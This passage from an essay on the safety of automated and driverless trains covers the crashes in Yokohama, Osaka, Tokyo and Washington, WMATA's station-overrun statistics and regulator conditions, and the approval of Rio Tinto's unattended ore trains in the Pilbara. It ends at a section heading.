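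Drivers are also less useful in other kinds of accident. A ministry review, *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ* (2022), notes that trains need several hundred metres to stop, so a driver who sees an obstacle can seldom avoid hitting it. Shin-Sugita was close to the best case for a human driver because the train was slow and anyone could feel the fault.

Drivers cause accidents as well. In 1992 a crewed train hit the wall at the end of the line at Toride, north-east of Tokyo, killing one person and injuring 251. According to MLIT's *重大な人的被害を生じた運転事故（昭和63年以降）*, a list of serious accidents since 1988, the train had lost its brakes because somebody had mishandled an earlier fault. The list also includes the 2005 derailment of a train that took a curve far too fast, which killed 107 people. Of its 19 accidents up to 2014, only Osaka's involved an automatic train, but ordinary railways carry so much more traffic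 that this comparison is weak evidence of which is safer.

### Three months with drivers in Yokohama

The company suspended the line after the crash and reopened it on 4 June 2019 with drivers at the controls. Ministry staff had attended test runs the night before. The Japan Times reported that about 60% of the usual trains ran and that they accelerated more gently on departure. Gentler acceleration gave a driver more time to react if another train set off backwards. The company had not yet established the cause, so it relied on drivers to catch a fault it could not rule out. The transport minister said driverless service could resume once the company had investigated the cause and taken steps to prevent a repeat.

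The company then made four changes to the trains:

1. A train cannot leave unless one of the direction wires is live, and it now reports the state of those wires to the station.
2. The motor controller drives the motors only when exactly one of the wires is live. This removes the "same as last time" row from the table.
3. The ATP applies the emergency brake if the wheels turn while both wires are dead.
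4. Trains no longer creep back automatically after overshooting a platform. Somebody has to correct the position by hand.

Any one of the first three measures would have prevented the accident or cut it short. The fourth deals with a fault that had not happened, but which the company and a government research laboratory identified while looking for other causes. They found that a faulty relay might swap the F and R signals, and the train could then run backwards even though all the wires appeared to be working. The company also protected the wiring throughout the fleet. It carried out the hazard analysis that the original design had lacked and found nothing else that needed correcting.

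A study group set up by the ministry judged the four changes at three meetings between 14 June and 19 July. It included academics, research institutes, ministry officials and all seven companies. The group accepted the changes because the Railway Technical Research Institute had examined them and found them effective, and because other companies already used similar measures. The institute was separate from the company and the manufacturer, though two of the institute's managers sat on the group. The company would decide when to resume automatic running.

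It did so in stages, which the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドライン 自動運転再開後の状況について* (2019) lists:

| Date in 2019 | People watching the trains | Trains run, compared with before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Safety staff aboard | 65% |
| 6 September | Staff on the platforms at the ends of the line | 98% |
| 5 October | Control centre only, as before | not given |
| 2 December | Control centre only | Full timetable, with extra trains |

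Safety staff rode on the automatic trains for only six days, which was long enough to find a mistake in the new circuits that showed up on every trip, but not a wire that took six years to wear through. The case for removing the staff again depended on the design changes. It was a good case because engineers could cut the F wire on a modified test train and see whether the train moved. Investigators had already cut the wire on an unmodified train in the depot, and that train ran backwards.

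Service jumped from 65% to 98%, which suggests that the company had been short of people to ride on the trains. A line planned for unattended running does not keep a full set of spare drivers. Putting operators back therefore meant running fewer trains, which gave the company a strong reason to hurry.

Unattended running returned 97 days after the accident and more than 17 months before the Board published its final report. In that report, the Board confirmed the cause on which the changes were based. It also recommended that the ministry make companies agree on who is responsible for what, analyse hazards before they begin a design, and verify the safety of the whole system when they finish. These practices were not in place across the industry when the company took its staff off, so the earlier decision dealt with the broken wire and left the way companies design trains for later. The study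 group had, however, begun to consider hazards other than running backwards, and at its third meeting it discussed how to analyse another serious one, brake failure.

### Osaka: crews for six years

Osaka's New Tram is a similar line, serving the city's southern port. According to Japan Trains Live, an unofficial website, it opened on 16 March 1981 with staff aboard and began running unattended on 20 October 1991. On 5 October 1993, an automatic train overran its stopping point at the Suminoekoen terminus and hit the buffer. MLIT lists 215 injured, more than 12 times as many as in Yokohama.

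The technical cause is much less clear. The ministry's list describes the overrun but doesn't give its cause, and The Japan Times reported in 2019 that investigators had blamed a system glitch. The Japan Transport Safety Board did not exist until 2008, which may be why there is no public account of the Osaka crash as detailed as the one for Yokohama.

Without knowing the cause, it is hard to tell whether a member of staff would have helped. Someone at the front could have seen that the train was entering the station too fast and pulled an emergency brake. That would probably have worked if the fault was in the command from the automatic system to the brakes, but it might have made no difference if the brakes themselves had failed.

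According to unofficial histories of the line, trains ran with crews from 19 November 1993 until unattended running resumed on 20 February 2000. Those dates need better confirmation, but the crewed period had certainly ended by 2019, when the ministry's interim report marked only one of Japan's driverless lines, at the Disney resort near Tokyo, as having attendants aboard.

If the dates are right, crews rode the trains for just over six years. It is unclear what evidence persuaded the city to take them off again. MLIT's list has no further accident of that size on the line, but the length of the period would have been weak evidence by itself, because the staff aboard may have helped to prevent crashes, as in Nuremberg, and the earlier crash rate is so uncertain. One crash in two years of unattended running suggests, very roughly, three crashes in six years and about a 4 or 5% chance of none,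 but a rate based on one crash is little better than a guess.

A log of the staff's interventions would be much more useful. If they had to brake ten times in six years because a train was about to overrun, the system was not ready, even though nobody was hurt. If the trains were driving themselves and the staff never had to brake for this reason, the six years would count as experience of the automatic system. Osaka may have kept such a log, but no published account of the line's return to unattended running cites one.

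Yokohama, by contrast, took the crews off its trains in 1994, the year after the Osaka crash. Its terminus at Shin-Sugita had several protections against a train that came in too fast, including 24.5 m of spare track, an overrun signal and a hydraulic buffer. In 2019 these were of little use against a train that was already in the station and set off in the wrong direction.

### Tokyo: a derailed train that the control centre could not see

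Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner has run unattended since it opened in 2008. On the night of 7 October 2021, an earthquake of magnitude 5.9 struck while a train was travelling at about 49 km/h on a viaduct near Toneri-koen station. *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* (Ishida and Ogawa, 2024) reports that a dispatcher in the control centre felt the shock and pressed a button to hold trains at stations, then pressed another to stop every moving train after an earthquake warning sounded.

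The train stopped at a set of points with the front wheels of its first car off the concrete track. The derailment injured 8 of the 29 passengers. Seismometers along the line had meanwhile cut off the power automatically.

About ten minutes later, the dispatcher asked for the power to be restored, intending to move the train to a station by remote control and let the passengers out. Nobody had checked whether the train had derailed. Sparks flew from the power rails, and smoke entered the cars. On the emergency phone, a passenger reported sparks, smoke and someone bleeding from the head, and asked the dispatcher to move the train to the next station.

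A driver could hardly have prevented the Tokyo derailment. The viaduct, which carried three tracks on one wide deck, rocked and lifted the train's guide wheels over the rail meant to hold them. But a staff member aboard could have looked at the front of the train and told the dispatcher not to switch on the power. In Yokohama, station staff were close enough to board the train about three minutes after the crash. In Tokyo, the passengers were on a viaduct between platforms, and the dispatcher's best source of information was any passenger who picked up the phone.

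The Board wanted the railway to inspect the trains and track along the whole section before restoring power after a strong earthquake. It also thought cameras in the cars would help dispatchers find injured people and guide an evacuation. It did not call for staff on the trains. The inspection rule would have prevented the sparks and smoke, but passengers, some of them injured, may have to wait longer on a stopped train until someone reaches them on foot.

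## Washington: automation switched off in 2009 and restored from 2024

Unlike the trains that crashed in Osaka and Yokohama, which had no staff aboard, the train that crashed in Washington, D.C., on 22 June 2009 had an operator in the cab. She and eight others on the train died. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) then had operators drive every train by hand, and did not resume automatic driving until December 2024. It now wants to make its busiest line capable of running with no staff aboard.

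### How an occupied track came to look empty

In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to the equipment that detects trains. The track is divided into about 3,000 electrical sections. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, the receiver energises a relay and ATP treats the section as empty. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the relay drops and ATP treats the section as occupied.

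This arrangement usually fails safely. A dead transmitter or a broken cable also stops the signal, so the next train waits even though the section is empty. The failure is dangerous when a false signal reaches the receiver while a train is standing on the section.

In the equipment room at Fort Totten station, an amplifier in a transmitter was producing stray pulses, which spread to a receiver through the metal rack and the shared power supply without passing through the rails. The pulses were synchronised with the real code, so the receiver accepted them and energised the relay. The train's wheels diverted the real signal as they should, but the stray pulses kept the relay energised.

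A routine replacement on 17 June had triggered the fault. A crew replaced the part that feeds the signal into the rails and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. For the next five days, the track section failed to detect almost every train. In later tests, it failed to detect trains at 55% power but not at 30% or 60%.

None of those trains came to harm, because they kept moving. ATP sends speed commands only to sections it treats as occupied, and a train that receives no command brakes. Each train lost its command on the faulty section, began to slow, and coasted into the next section, where detection worked. On the 22nd, traffic was congested and the operator of train 214 was driving by hand at about 40 km/h, though 72 km/h was allowed. The train was too slow to coast out of the 225 m faulty section and stopped inside it, undetected.

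He broke the rules by driving manually because he did not trust ATO to stop the train in the right place at stations. The same complaint came up again in 2025.

Train 112, running in automatic mode, had already stopped behind him. At 4:57:20 p.m., ATP changed the train's speed command from zero to 55 mph (89 km/h), and ATO accelerated the train. The trains collided less than a minute later at about 79 km/h. Train 112's front car lost most of its survivable space. It belonged to an old series that the NTSB had urged WMATA in 2006 to retire or strengthen.

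ATO worked correctly throughout, driving the train at the speed ATP allowed. The track section would still have failed to detect train 214 if ATO had been driving it.

### What the operator could see

Investigators found the emergency brake button of train 112 pressed down, so the operator had seen the danger and reacted. To find out how much time she had, they placed two similar trains on the same track at the same time of day. The stopped train came partly into view at 360 m, round a curve and past a fence, and fully into view at 143 m. If she had braked as soon as the whole train was visible, she would still have hit it at about 39 km/h, and if she had braked three seconds later, at 71 km/h. The NTSB concluded that once she could see the whole train, she had too little time to stop.

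She might have stopped in time if she had reacted to the partial view. The NTSB's figures imply a stopping distance of roughly 180 m, which would have given her about 8 seconds from the first glimpse to start braking. In that time she would have had to realize that the train ahead was stationary and that ATP had failed to detect it. A passenger remembered her announcing, during the earlier stop, that there was a train ahead. She could not have seen it from there, so she probably assumed, correctly, that ATP had stopped her for the usual reason. When ATP allowed the train to move again, she had good reason to think that the track had cleared. The NTSB cites research showing that people who supervise very reliable automation often fail to notice when it goes wrong.

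Four years earlier, two operators had prevented collisions by stopping their trains in time. On 7 June 2005, a section of track between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a stopped train. The operator of the next train, which was in automatic mode, saw the stopped train and halted about 15 m short of it. When the first train moved off, the second pulled forward onto the faulty section, and a third train came up behind. Its operator hit the emergency brake and stopped with about 6 m to spare.

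Operators prevented two of these three potential collisions. They are a valuable backup for a protection system with such a fault, but not nearly good enough to replace a working one. If WMATA had taken operators off these trains in 2005, it would probably have had a serious crash that year.

### The better test and the 8,000 alarms

WMATA's engineers never found the cause of the 2005 failure. They suspected a short circuit between two cables and replaced every component. One engineer kept the old parts in his office, and when investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same stray pulses as at Fort Totten. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn section had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

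The engineers found that a section could detect a train near its ends and miss one in the middle. Technicians test a section by laying a shunt, an electrical connection that simulates a train's wheels, across the rails. A bulletin of 19 June 2005 told them to do this in the middle of the section as well as at the transmitter end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the crash knew about this procedure.

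On 17 June 2009, after the crew had replaced the part at Fort Totten, technicians on a scheduled inspection tested the section with a single shunt near one end, and it passed. After the fatal crash five days later, investigators put a shunt in the middle and the section did not detect it. The 2005 test would have found the fault on 17 June.

The section also kept switching between occupied and empty with no train on it, which railway staff call "bobbing". The crew stayed to watch two trains go through, reported that the section was still bobbing, and went off duty. Their leader believed that the section had detected the first train, but the recorded data show that it had not. The control centre opened a work order, but nobody had acted on it by the time of the crash.

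Controllers received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. About 100 bad sections caused most of them. WMATA classed these alarms as minor, and the software acknowledged and deleted any minor alarm that nobody responded to within 60 seconds. The NTSB thought that the volume would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and it was not clear what they were supposed to do about such an alarm. The software would have raised alarms about the Fort Totten section among the thousands of others.

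Unlike the companies in Yokohama, WMATA had a fault tree analysis of train collisions, commissioned in 1980. But the analysts did not consider failures of components in the train control system, and such an analysis helps little if it assumes that the protection system works.

### Manual driving and a stronger overseer

After the crash, WMATA had operators drive by hand with ATP still switched on, although ATP had failed and the automatic driving had worked. An operator at the controls may be more alert than one who is only watching, but would have received the same false command to go. WMATA addressed the cause by searching its data twice a day for track sections that had stopped detecting trains, and by testing sections for the stray pulses, which it found in 20 of the first 96.

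Operators drove the trains manually for 15 years. Fortune reports that Randy Clarke, WMATA's chief executive, said the crash had "paralyzed" the agency's plans for many years. Public fear of automation probably caused part of the delay, but there were also technical reasons. DCist's *Metrorail safety commission says automatic train operation not ready* reports that in 2023, tests of ATO produced speed commands above the intended limit, and some trains ran through stations at full speed.

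By then, Metrorail had a new safety overseer. The NTSB had criticised the previous one, a committee of officials from the three local governments, as ineffective and having too little authority. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, which eventually replaced it, can suspend service, withdraw equipment and impose fines, according to its *Annual Report on WMSC Operations* (2026). WMATA does not always cooperate with the commission. In December 2025, a magistrate judge granted the commission's request to enforce a subpoena for documents about staff health and fitness, and WMATA filed objections.

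WMATA needs the commission's "concurrence" before putting into service any project that the commission selects for close review. Concurrence means that WMATA has properly carried out its own safety certification process for identifying and addressing hazards. This is a weaker standard than the equivalence test, because the commission can concur without finding that ATO is at least as safe as manual driving.

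### Red Line overruns in the first 16 weeks

The commission agreed to ATO on the Red Line in December 2024, and automatic driving began on the 15th. Operators stayed in the cab, which makes this GoA2. End-to-end travel time on the line fell from 70 to 66 minutes. WMATA expected ATO to save about $7 million a year once it covered every line.

A train in ATO starts to slow down for a station when it detects a marker between the rails about 820 m before the middle of the platform. Further markers correct its estimate of the remaining distance. Stopping beyond the end of the platform is called a station overrun. WMATA does not let a train that overruns open its doors at the station, so its passengers miss their stop. Most trains are as long as the platforms, at eight cars, so there is little room for error.

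WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) gives the number of overruns in each period, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Red Line overruns in ATO | Per day | Overruns in manual driving | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Dec – 15 Jan | 84 | 2.6 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 16 Jan – 15 Feb | 69 | 2.2 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 16 Feb – 15 Mar | 46 | 1.6 | 25 | 0.9 |
| 16 Mar – 5 Apr | 13 | 0.6 | 17 | 0.8 |

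The ATO column adds up to 212 overruns in 674,249 automatic stops, or one in about 3,200. WMATA does not give the number of manual stops, but the whole system makes 1.15 million stops a month, which is about 4.2 million over these 112 days. Subtracting the automatic stops leaves roughly 3.6 million manual ones. There were 90 overruns in manual operation, or one in about 40,000 stops. On this estimate, a train in ATO was 12 times as likely to overrun as one driven by hand.

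The estimate assumes that the stop counts are comparable, which they may not be. Automatic stops make up 16% of the estimated total, but a commission engineer quoted in FOX 5's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns* put the Red Line at just over 25% of the system. If automatic stops were a quarter of all stops, the ratio would be about 7.

WMATA preferred to say that trains had stopped correctly 99.97% of the time, close to the 99.98% at two other transit agencies. With 1.15 million stops a month, each hundredth of a percentage point means another 115 overruns, a difference that looks tiny as a percentage. The other agencies also have platforms longer than their trains, so a train can overshoot slightly and still be alongside the platform.

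ATO did better in the last three weeks than on average, overrunning about once in 10,000 stops, or about four times as often as operators did. WMATA had by then issued new guidance to operators, and on 22 March it began disabling a button in the cab that cancels a station stop. Operators had been pressing it by mistake, causing some of the overruns blamed on ATO. Other overruns occurred because some cars of the 7000 series, WMATA's newest type in service, detected markers that were not there. This fault caused nearly 50 overruns at a single station, Judiciary Square.

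### Why zero red signals proved little

WMATA's main safety argument for ATO was that it prevents trains from passing red signals. In April 2025, WMATA told its board that no train had done so on the Red Line since ATO began, while three had on the lines where operators were driving.

Operators passed three red signals in 3.6 million manual stops. If that is the normal rate, 674,249 stops under ATO would produce about 0.56 overruns, and the Poisson formula used earlier for collisions gives about a 57% chance of seeing none. WMATA's record of no overruns under ATO is therefore consistent with ATO being exactly as likely as an operator to pass a red signal.

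This calculation assumes that the number of stops is a fair measure of how often trains meet red signals, that the Red Line is no different from the others in this respect, and that the overruns are independent. It also treats a rate based on three events as exact. Using the engineer's 25% share instead raises the expected number of overruns to 1 and lowers the chance of having none to 37%, which doesn't change the conclusion. At the rate it was making automatic stops, the Red Line would have needed about 19 months without an overrun to bring the chance down to 5%.

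A better argument for WMATA's claim is that ATO follows speed commands and does not get distracted. That argument is based on the system's design and may well be right, but the count of zero adds almost no support to it.

### A refusal, then agreement with six conditions

WMATA planned to start ATO on the Green Line on 13 April 2025, but the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission refused permission on 3 April. The commission's *Minutes* (2025) explain that WMATA could not determine whether the overruns were isolated or systemwide, and that more overruns meant more chances of a train hitting workers or equipment on the track. WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* reports that Paul Smith, the engineer in charge of the review, told the commissioners that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations". The commission let ATO continue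 on the Red Line so that WMATA could study and fix the problem.

WMATA tested more than 1,300 station stops on the Green Line, too few to measure the overrun rate reliably. At the Red Line's average rate, 1,300 stops would produce an average of 0.4 overruns, and WMATA would have found none about two-thirds of the time.

The commission's requests on 5 May included a formal committee to review every overrun, dates for disabling the cancel button, and checks on whether staff were following the rules. It also asked when WMATA would finish correcting the antennas on the 7000-series cars. WMATA had made this correction in 2024 to prevent overruns, but discovered in mid-April that it had been compromised. WMATA answered on 13 May, and a week later the commission agreed to ATO on the Green and Yellow lines. Those lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line. In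 WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025), Smith attributes this partly to better management of human error.

The commission agreed to ATO on the remaining three lines, Blue, Orange and Silver, on 12 June. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) lists the six conditions. WMATA had to:

1. finish correcting the antennas on the 7000-series cars;
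2. disable the cancel button on those cars;
3. keep analysing overruns and have its committee document their causes and the remedies;
4. check that staff follow the rules, and report the results regularly;
5. produce a single detailed technical analysis of overruns, covering at least 180 days of ATO on all lines at once;
6. evaluate its training, especially for operators, in the light of what the overruns revealed, and revise it where needed.

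These are sensible conditions for learning about a system in service, and the fifth required evidence that WMATA could not have collected beforehand. But none of them sets a number of overruns at which trains must return to manual driving. The commission had already told WMATA that the agency's goal of 99% accuracy was only a performance baseline, not a safety threshold, but it did not set a threshold itself. It would therefore have to judge the results of the 180-day analysis without a limit set in advance.

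### Five times as many overruns

Between 1 January and 29 October 2025, trains overran stations 538 times, compared with 111 times in the same months of 2024, when operators mostly drove by hand. Trains probably made a similar number of station stops in both periods, since both figures cover the whole system for ten months. So ATO brought nearly five times as many overruns, even though most lines used it for only part of the 2025 period.

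Overruns also became less frequent during the period the total covers. If the two bodies count overruns in the same way, WMATA's table implies that about 245 of the 538 happened before 6 April. The other 290 or so happened over the following 207 days, an average of 1.4 a day, compared with 2.7 a day across the whole system during the first 16 weeks of ATO on the Red Line. The rate roughly halved while ATO spread to every line. It was well below the 1,000 a year that a commission official had feared, but still almost four times the 2024 rate.

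The manual rate is also uncertain. Operators had about 11 overruns a month in 2024 but about 24 a month in the winter of 2024–25, when fewer of them were driving by hand. Perhaps staff had begun to report overruns more carefully because overruns were getting attention. If the lower rate is correct, the Red Line's first 16 weeks of restored automation look about 30 times worse than manual driving, instead of 12.

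### Is an overrun a safety event?

WMATA argued that an overrun is mainly a service problem. The Federal Transit Administration does not require agencies to report overruns, and WMATA knew of no comparable agency that tracks them as safety events. The Judiciary Square fault was unrelated to ATP, which continued to detect trains and keep them apart. Track workers have their own protection, which does not depend on whether trains are driven manually or automatically.

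The commission said that a train that goes beyond the platform might strike a worker or equipment there. If there is a fire or a crime aboard, passengers may be unable to get out onto the platform, and police may be unable to get in.

WMATA is probably right that a typical overrun hurts nobody. The 212 overruns on the Red Line would be strong evidence of danger only if many of them had nearly hurt someone, and neither side offered a count of near misses. But the commission had good reason to insist on explanations, because until WMATA knew why trains were missing their stops, it couldn't rule out a cause that might lead to something worse. WMATA had also once before grown used to a frequent fault that seemed minor. Overruns are a useful measure too, because they are common enough for WMATA to see its fixes working within weeks, whereas an effect on collisions would take many years to see.

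### What the commission found in 2026

Overruns were still "a significant safety concern" in March 2026, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). WMATA had traced them to braking characteristics, software, track conditions and the way operators worked. The 7000-series cars were the hardest to fix. After years of manual service, they had run little in ATO before it went into use across the system, so WMATA and the commission had to learn how they behaved in ATO while they were carrying passengers.

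New software was on trial by then. During a night test in November 2025, one train stopped short of McPherson Square station because its estimate of the distance differed from the expected distance. The operator pressed a button to restart ATO, and the train entered the station at about 8 km/h. On another run, the train stopped halfway along the platform. Both failures were safe, but the first required action from the operator, and an unattended train would need another way to recover.

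The record on red-signal overruns was also worse than WMATA had suggested. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection 3* (2026) reports an average of one overrun a month in 2025 and six in the first 3.2 months of 2026, which it calls an increase of nearly 90%. This is also weak evidence, because if the true rate had stayed at one a month, there would still be about a 10% chance of six or more in that time. Judging ATO's effect would also require knowing which of the six trains a person was driving. The figures do show that overruns continued after ATO was adopted everywhere. The commission was concerned enough that an inspector spent about ten hours in June tracing operators' actions and radio messages, according to its *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026).

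While investigating one of the overruns, in which a train passed a red signal near West Falls Church on 20 February, the commission's investigators learned of alarms suggesting that a track section elsewhere had stopped detecting a train. WMATA's engineers found that detection had worked throughout and that a temporary change to some equipment the night before had set off the alarms. Staff who make such changes must now stay until trains are running and confirm with the control centre that everything is working before they leave. In 2009, the crew at Fort Totten stayed for two trains and left while the track section was still switching between occupied and vacant.

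### The plan for a Red Line without operators

On 23 April 2026, WMATA's board endorsed a plan to modernise the Red Line, the first step in automating the whole system. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) sets aside $913 million over six years. Its *Rail Modernization Quarterly Update* (2026) estimates the full cost at $1.6 billion and calls the project the first conversion of an existing line to automation in the United States. WMATA hopes the federal government will pay up to 60%.

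The line would be "capable of" GoA4, which leaves open when, or whether, WMATA would remove the operators. Washingtonian's *DC’s Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains* says the work would be finished in 2032 at the earliest and depends on federal money. WTOP's *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) reports that the operators' union called removing operators premature.

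The plan starts with a new signalling system, in which trains and trackside equipment communicate continuously by radio. Platform doors and obstacle sensors come next, and the change in how WMATA runs the trains comes last. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* stresses that each step is useful by itself. This order could also produce good evidence. If operators stay aboard for a few years after the new signalling goes in, WMATA can learn how well it detects and separates trains while someone is still there to brake, and can log each time they have to.

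Much of the expected safety benefit comes from platform doors. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) supports installing them by listing 6 deaths in 2024, 8 in 2025 and 10 in 2026 by July, along with 123 cases of trespassing in each of 2024 and 2025. If most of those deaths involved people on the track, the doors could save more lives every year or two than the Fort Totten crash took. They would do so with or without an operator on the train, so a fair comparison would be between unattended trains and trains with an operator and platform doors, rather than today's Red Line.

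Platform doors also make stopping accuracy more important. A train that stops a metre or two off may still be alongside the platform, but its doors won't line up with the platform doors. WMATA has budgeted for platform doors at 20 of the line's 27 stations and may extend them to the rest. At any station without them, sensors would have to replace the operator in detecting people on the track, as they do in Nuremberg.

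So far, five experts from transit agencies in Honolulu, Copenhagen, London and Madrid have reviewed the plan at WMATA's request. They supported the aim of GoA4 and recommended that WMATA examine whether its existing equipment, including the railcars, is reliable enough for it. They reviewed the planning, and there is not yet a safety case to assess. WMATA expects to hire an independent safety assessor in the summer of 2027 and, that November, to finish describing how the new railway would operate.

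## Rio Tinto's ore trains: running with a driver aboard before running with none

The mining company Rio Tinto runs iron ore trains with nobody aboard in the Pilbara, a thinly populated region of Western Australia. Before removing the drivers, it ran trains automatically for more than 3 million km with drivers aboard, ready to take over. The trains carry no passengers, so there is nobody to evacuate when one stops or derails. But vehicles, people and cattle can get onto the track far more easily than onto a metro line, and a loaded train takes a long time to stop.

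### Watching an open line from 1,500 km away

*Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia* (Doggett, 2018), a presentation by a director of the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), describes trains of 240 wagons that are 2.4 km long and weigh 35,500 tonnes. If, in round numbers, such a train were travelling at 72 km/h and braked at 0.2 m/s², it would need 1 km and 100 seconds to stop. A driver who saw a car stuck on a level crossing 300 m ahead could slow the train only to about 60 km/h before it hit the car.

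AutoHaul, as Rio Tinto calls its system, therefore detects obstacles from the crossing instead of from the cab. According to Jackson (2019), who interviewed the company's rail adviser Shaun Robertson, crossings with warning lights and barriers also have sensors that detect obstructions. Cameras switch on as a train approaches so that controllers in Perth, 1,500 km away, can see the crossing. If the sensors detect a vehicle, the signalling shortens the distance the train is permitted to travel, and the train stops before the crossing. This works well for a car that has been stuck for several minutes. If a car drives onto the crossing 20 seconds before the train arrives, neither the sensors nor a driver can prevent the collision.

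The trains pass through 42 public crossings, according to National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, which reports a talk by AutoHaul's principal engineer, Lido Costa. Another 61 private crossings, which serve farms and utilities, have no warning equipment. Rio Tinto replaced the gates there with new procedures and trained people in them, so safety at these crossings depends partly on people following the procedures.

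Jackson mentions no sensor for detecting obstacles between crossings. Each locomotive has a collision detector and a video recorder, and after an impact a controller reviews the footage and decides whether the train may continue. If a cow or a person is on the open track, controllers may find out only after the train hits them. A driver could seldom have stopped in time, but could have sounded the horn. The main argument for accepting this risk is that few people are there.

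Rio Tinto also had to replace the driver's response to equipment faults. Trackside detectors check for overheated axle bearings and for equipment dragging under a wagon. The train now stops automatically if equipment is dragging, and is limited to 40 km/h until the next defined stopping point if a bearing is hot. Rio Tinto also connected track workers' existing electronic protection to AutoHaul, with satellite positioning as a second way to locate trains and staff.

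If a train stops on the main line and needs attention, a "rapid response" team goes out to it. The teams include former train drivers and are stationed at several places around the network. They look for the fault, make minor repairs, and either help the control centre restart ATO or drive the train away. An ore train can usually stand until they arrive, so stopping is a better safe state here than on a metro full of passengers. Rio Tinto still uses drivers in the ports and coastal yards, at the loading stations of two mines, and on the extra locomotives that push trains up steep grades.

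### Three million kilometres with a driver aboard

The equipment has four modes, and Rio Tinto introduced them in order. Drivers first drove by hand with the new signalling and ATP, then drove with advice from the software, then supervised while ATO drove. Finally, trains ran with nobody aboard. Each stage added one main change, so engineers had a better chance of tracing a new problem to its cause. The approval dates below come from ONRSR's *Annual Report 2017–2018* (2018), and most of the distances come from Rio Tinto's announcements.

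| Date | Stage | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Automatic running begins, with drivers aboard | About half of all train-km by October 2017 |
| July 2017 | ONRSR approves a trial with nobody aboard | – |
| Announced 2 October 2017 | First test with nobody aboard | Nearly 100 km |
| May 2018 | ONRSR accredits Rio Tinto for unattended trains | More than 3 million km with drivers aboard |
| 10 July 2018 | First unattended delivery of ore | 280 km |
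| October 2018 | Unattended running expands | 34 trains a day on average |
| February 2019 | 51 of 57 trainsets run unattended | 90% of trains |

The other six trainsets kept their drivers because they were too near the end of their lives to be worth converting.

A trial with a driver aboard is a good way to measure what happens on most trips. Robertson told Jackson that on one section of about 25 minutes, running times varied by 5 minutes either way between drivers but by only 30 seconds under ATO. Such a trial can also show how often the driver had to act, which matters more for safety. Developers of driverless cars use safety drivers in the same way.

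Rio Tinto gave the distance, but neither Jackson nor ONRSR gives the number of times drivers intervened. Even if drivers never had to prevent an accident in those 3 million km, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at one such event per million km. Rio Tinto's trains travel more than 8 million km a year, according to masstransit.network's *Rio Tinto begins first journey of “world’s largest, longest robot”*. So even after a trial with no such events, trains running without drivers could still need one to prevent an accident about eight times a year.

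If drivers intervened, engineers would have to classify each intervention. A driver may brake to prevent a collision, to be cautious, or a few seconds before the automatic system would have braked anyway. Engineers can often tell which from the recorded speeds and signals. These records are less useful when a driver hears an odd noise and stops to investigate, because nobody learns whether the detectors would have caught the fault.

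The trial also does little to test the procedures that replace the driver. While a driver is aboard, Rio Tinto does not have to find out how long a response team takes to reach a stopped train at night, or whether a controller can diagnose a fault from Perth.

Running with nobody aboard tests these things, but Rio Tinto had little public evidence from such runs when it gained approval. iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval* reports that the company had announced only one, of about 100 km. Staff from Rio Tinto and ONRSR watched that train from the ground and from Perth, according to ProcessOnline's *Rio Tinto completes first fully autonomous rail journey in WA* (2017), so it was not an ordinary trip. There may have been other such runs, because Doggett mentions a series of journeys in a "controlled environment".

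Rio Tinto then expanded driverless running quickly, passing 1 million km by January 2019, according to Infrastructure Magazine's *World-first autonomous trains at work in the Pilbara* (2019). Most of the evidence about driverless trains therefore came after the decision to allow them. That was reasonable for freight on a nearly empty line, with a gradual introduction and teams ready to recover trains, but it would be much harder to justify with passengers aboard.

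### What the regulator asked for

According to ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023–2024* (2024), the regulator accredits an organisation that has the "competence and capacity" to run the railway it proposes, and can attach conditions. The company must also manage risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Australian law does not set a test of equivalence with drivers, so the company could comply while doing one of its old drivers' tasks less well, if doing better was impracticable. Matching the drivers would not be enough if a cheap improvement remained.

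ONRSR first approved a single movement in a yard. Its staff then examined equipment in the field, attended trials on the railway and visited the laboratory that tested the signalling software. They also reviewed how Rio Tinto would control the existing risks and consulted the project's independent safety assessor. Costa says that assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia had to sign off the system's safety, and that winning ONRSR's approval was one of the project's biggest challenges.

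Doggett lists the subjects ONRSR considered, including level crossings, the protection of track workers, staff training, the collision detector, and whether the people who would maintain the system had learned enough from those who built it. ONRSR had no precedent and had to decide which safety standards were suitable. IEC 62267, the standard behind the grades of automation, covers urban trains rather than ore trains on an open line.

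The final approval came "with Conditions". Doggett does not say what they were, and ONRSR's annual report announces the accreditation without mentioning them. The report says only that ONRSR continues to monitor the trains through inspections and audits.

Robertson told Jackson that the biggest safety gain is on the roads, because drivers no longer have to drive to remote places to change shifts. This is plausible, since long drives in the outback are dangerous and there are rarely people near the trains. The gain belongs in a comparison with the old railway only if "the system" includes the journey to work. A full comparison would count the road trips that drivers no longer make, subtract the trips that response teams now make to stranded trains, and report both separately from accidents on the track.

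### Three derailments without a published cause

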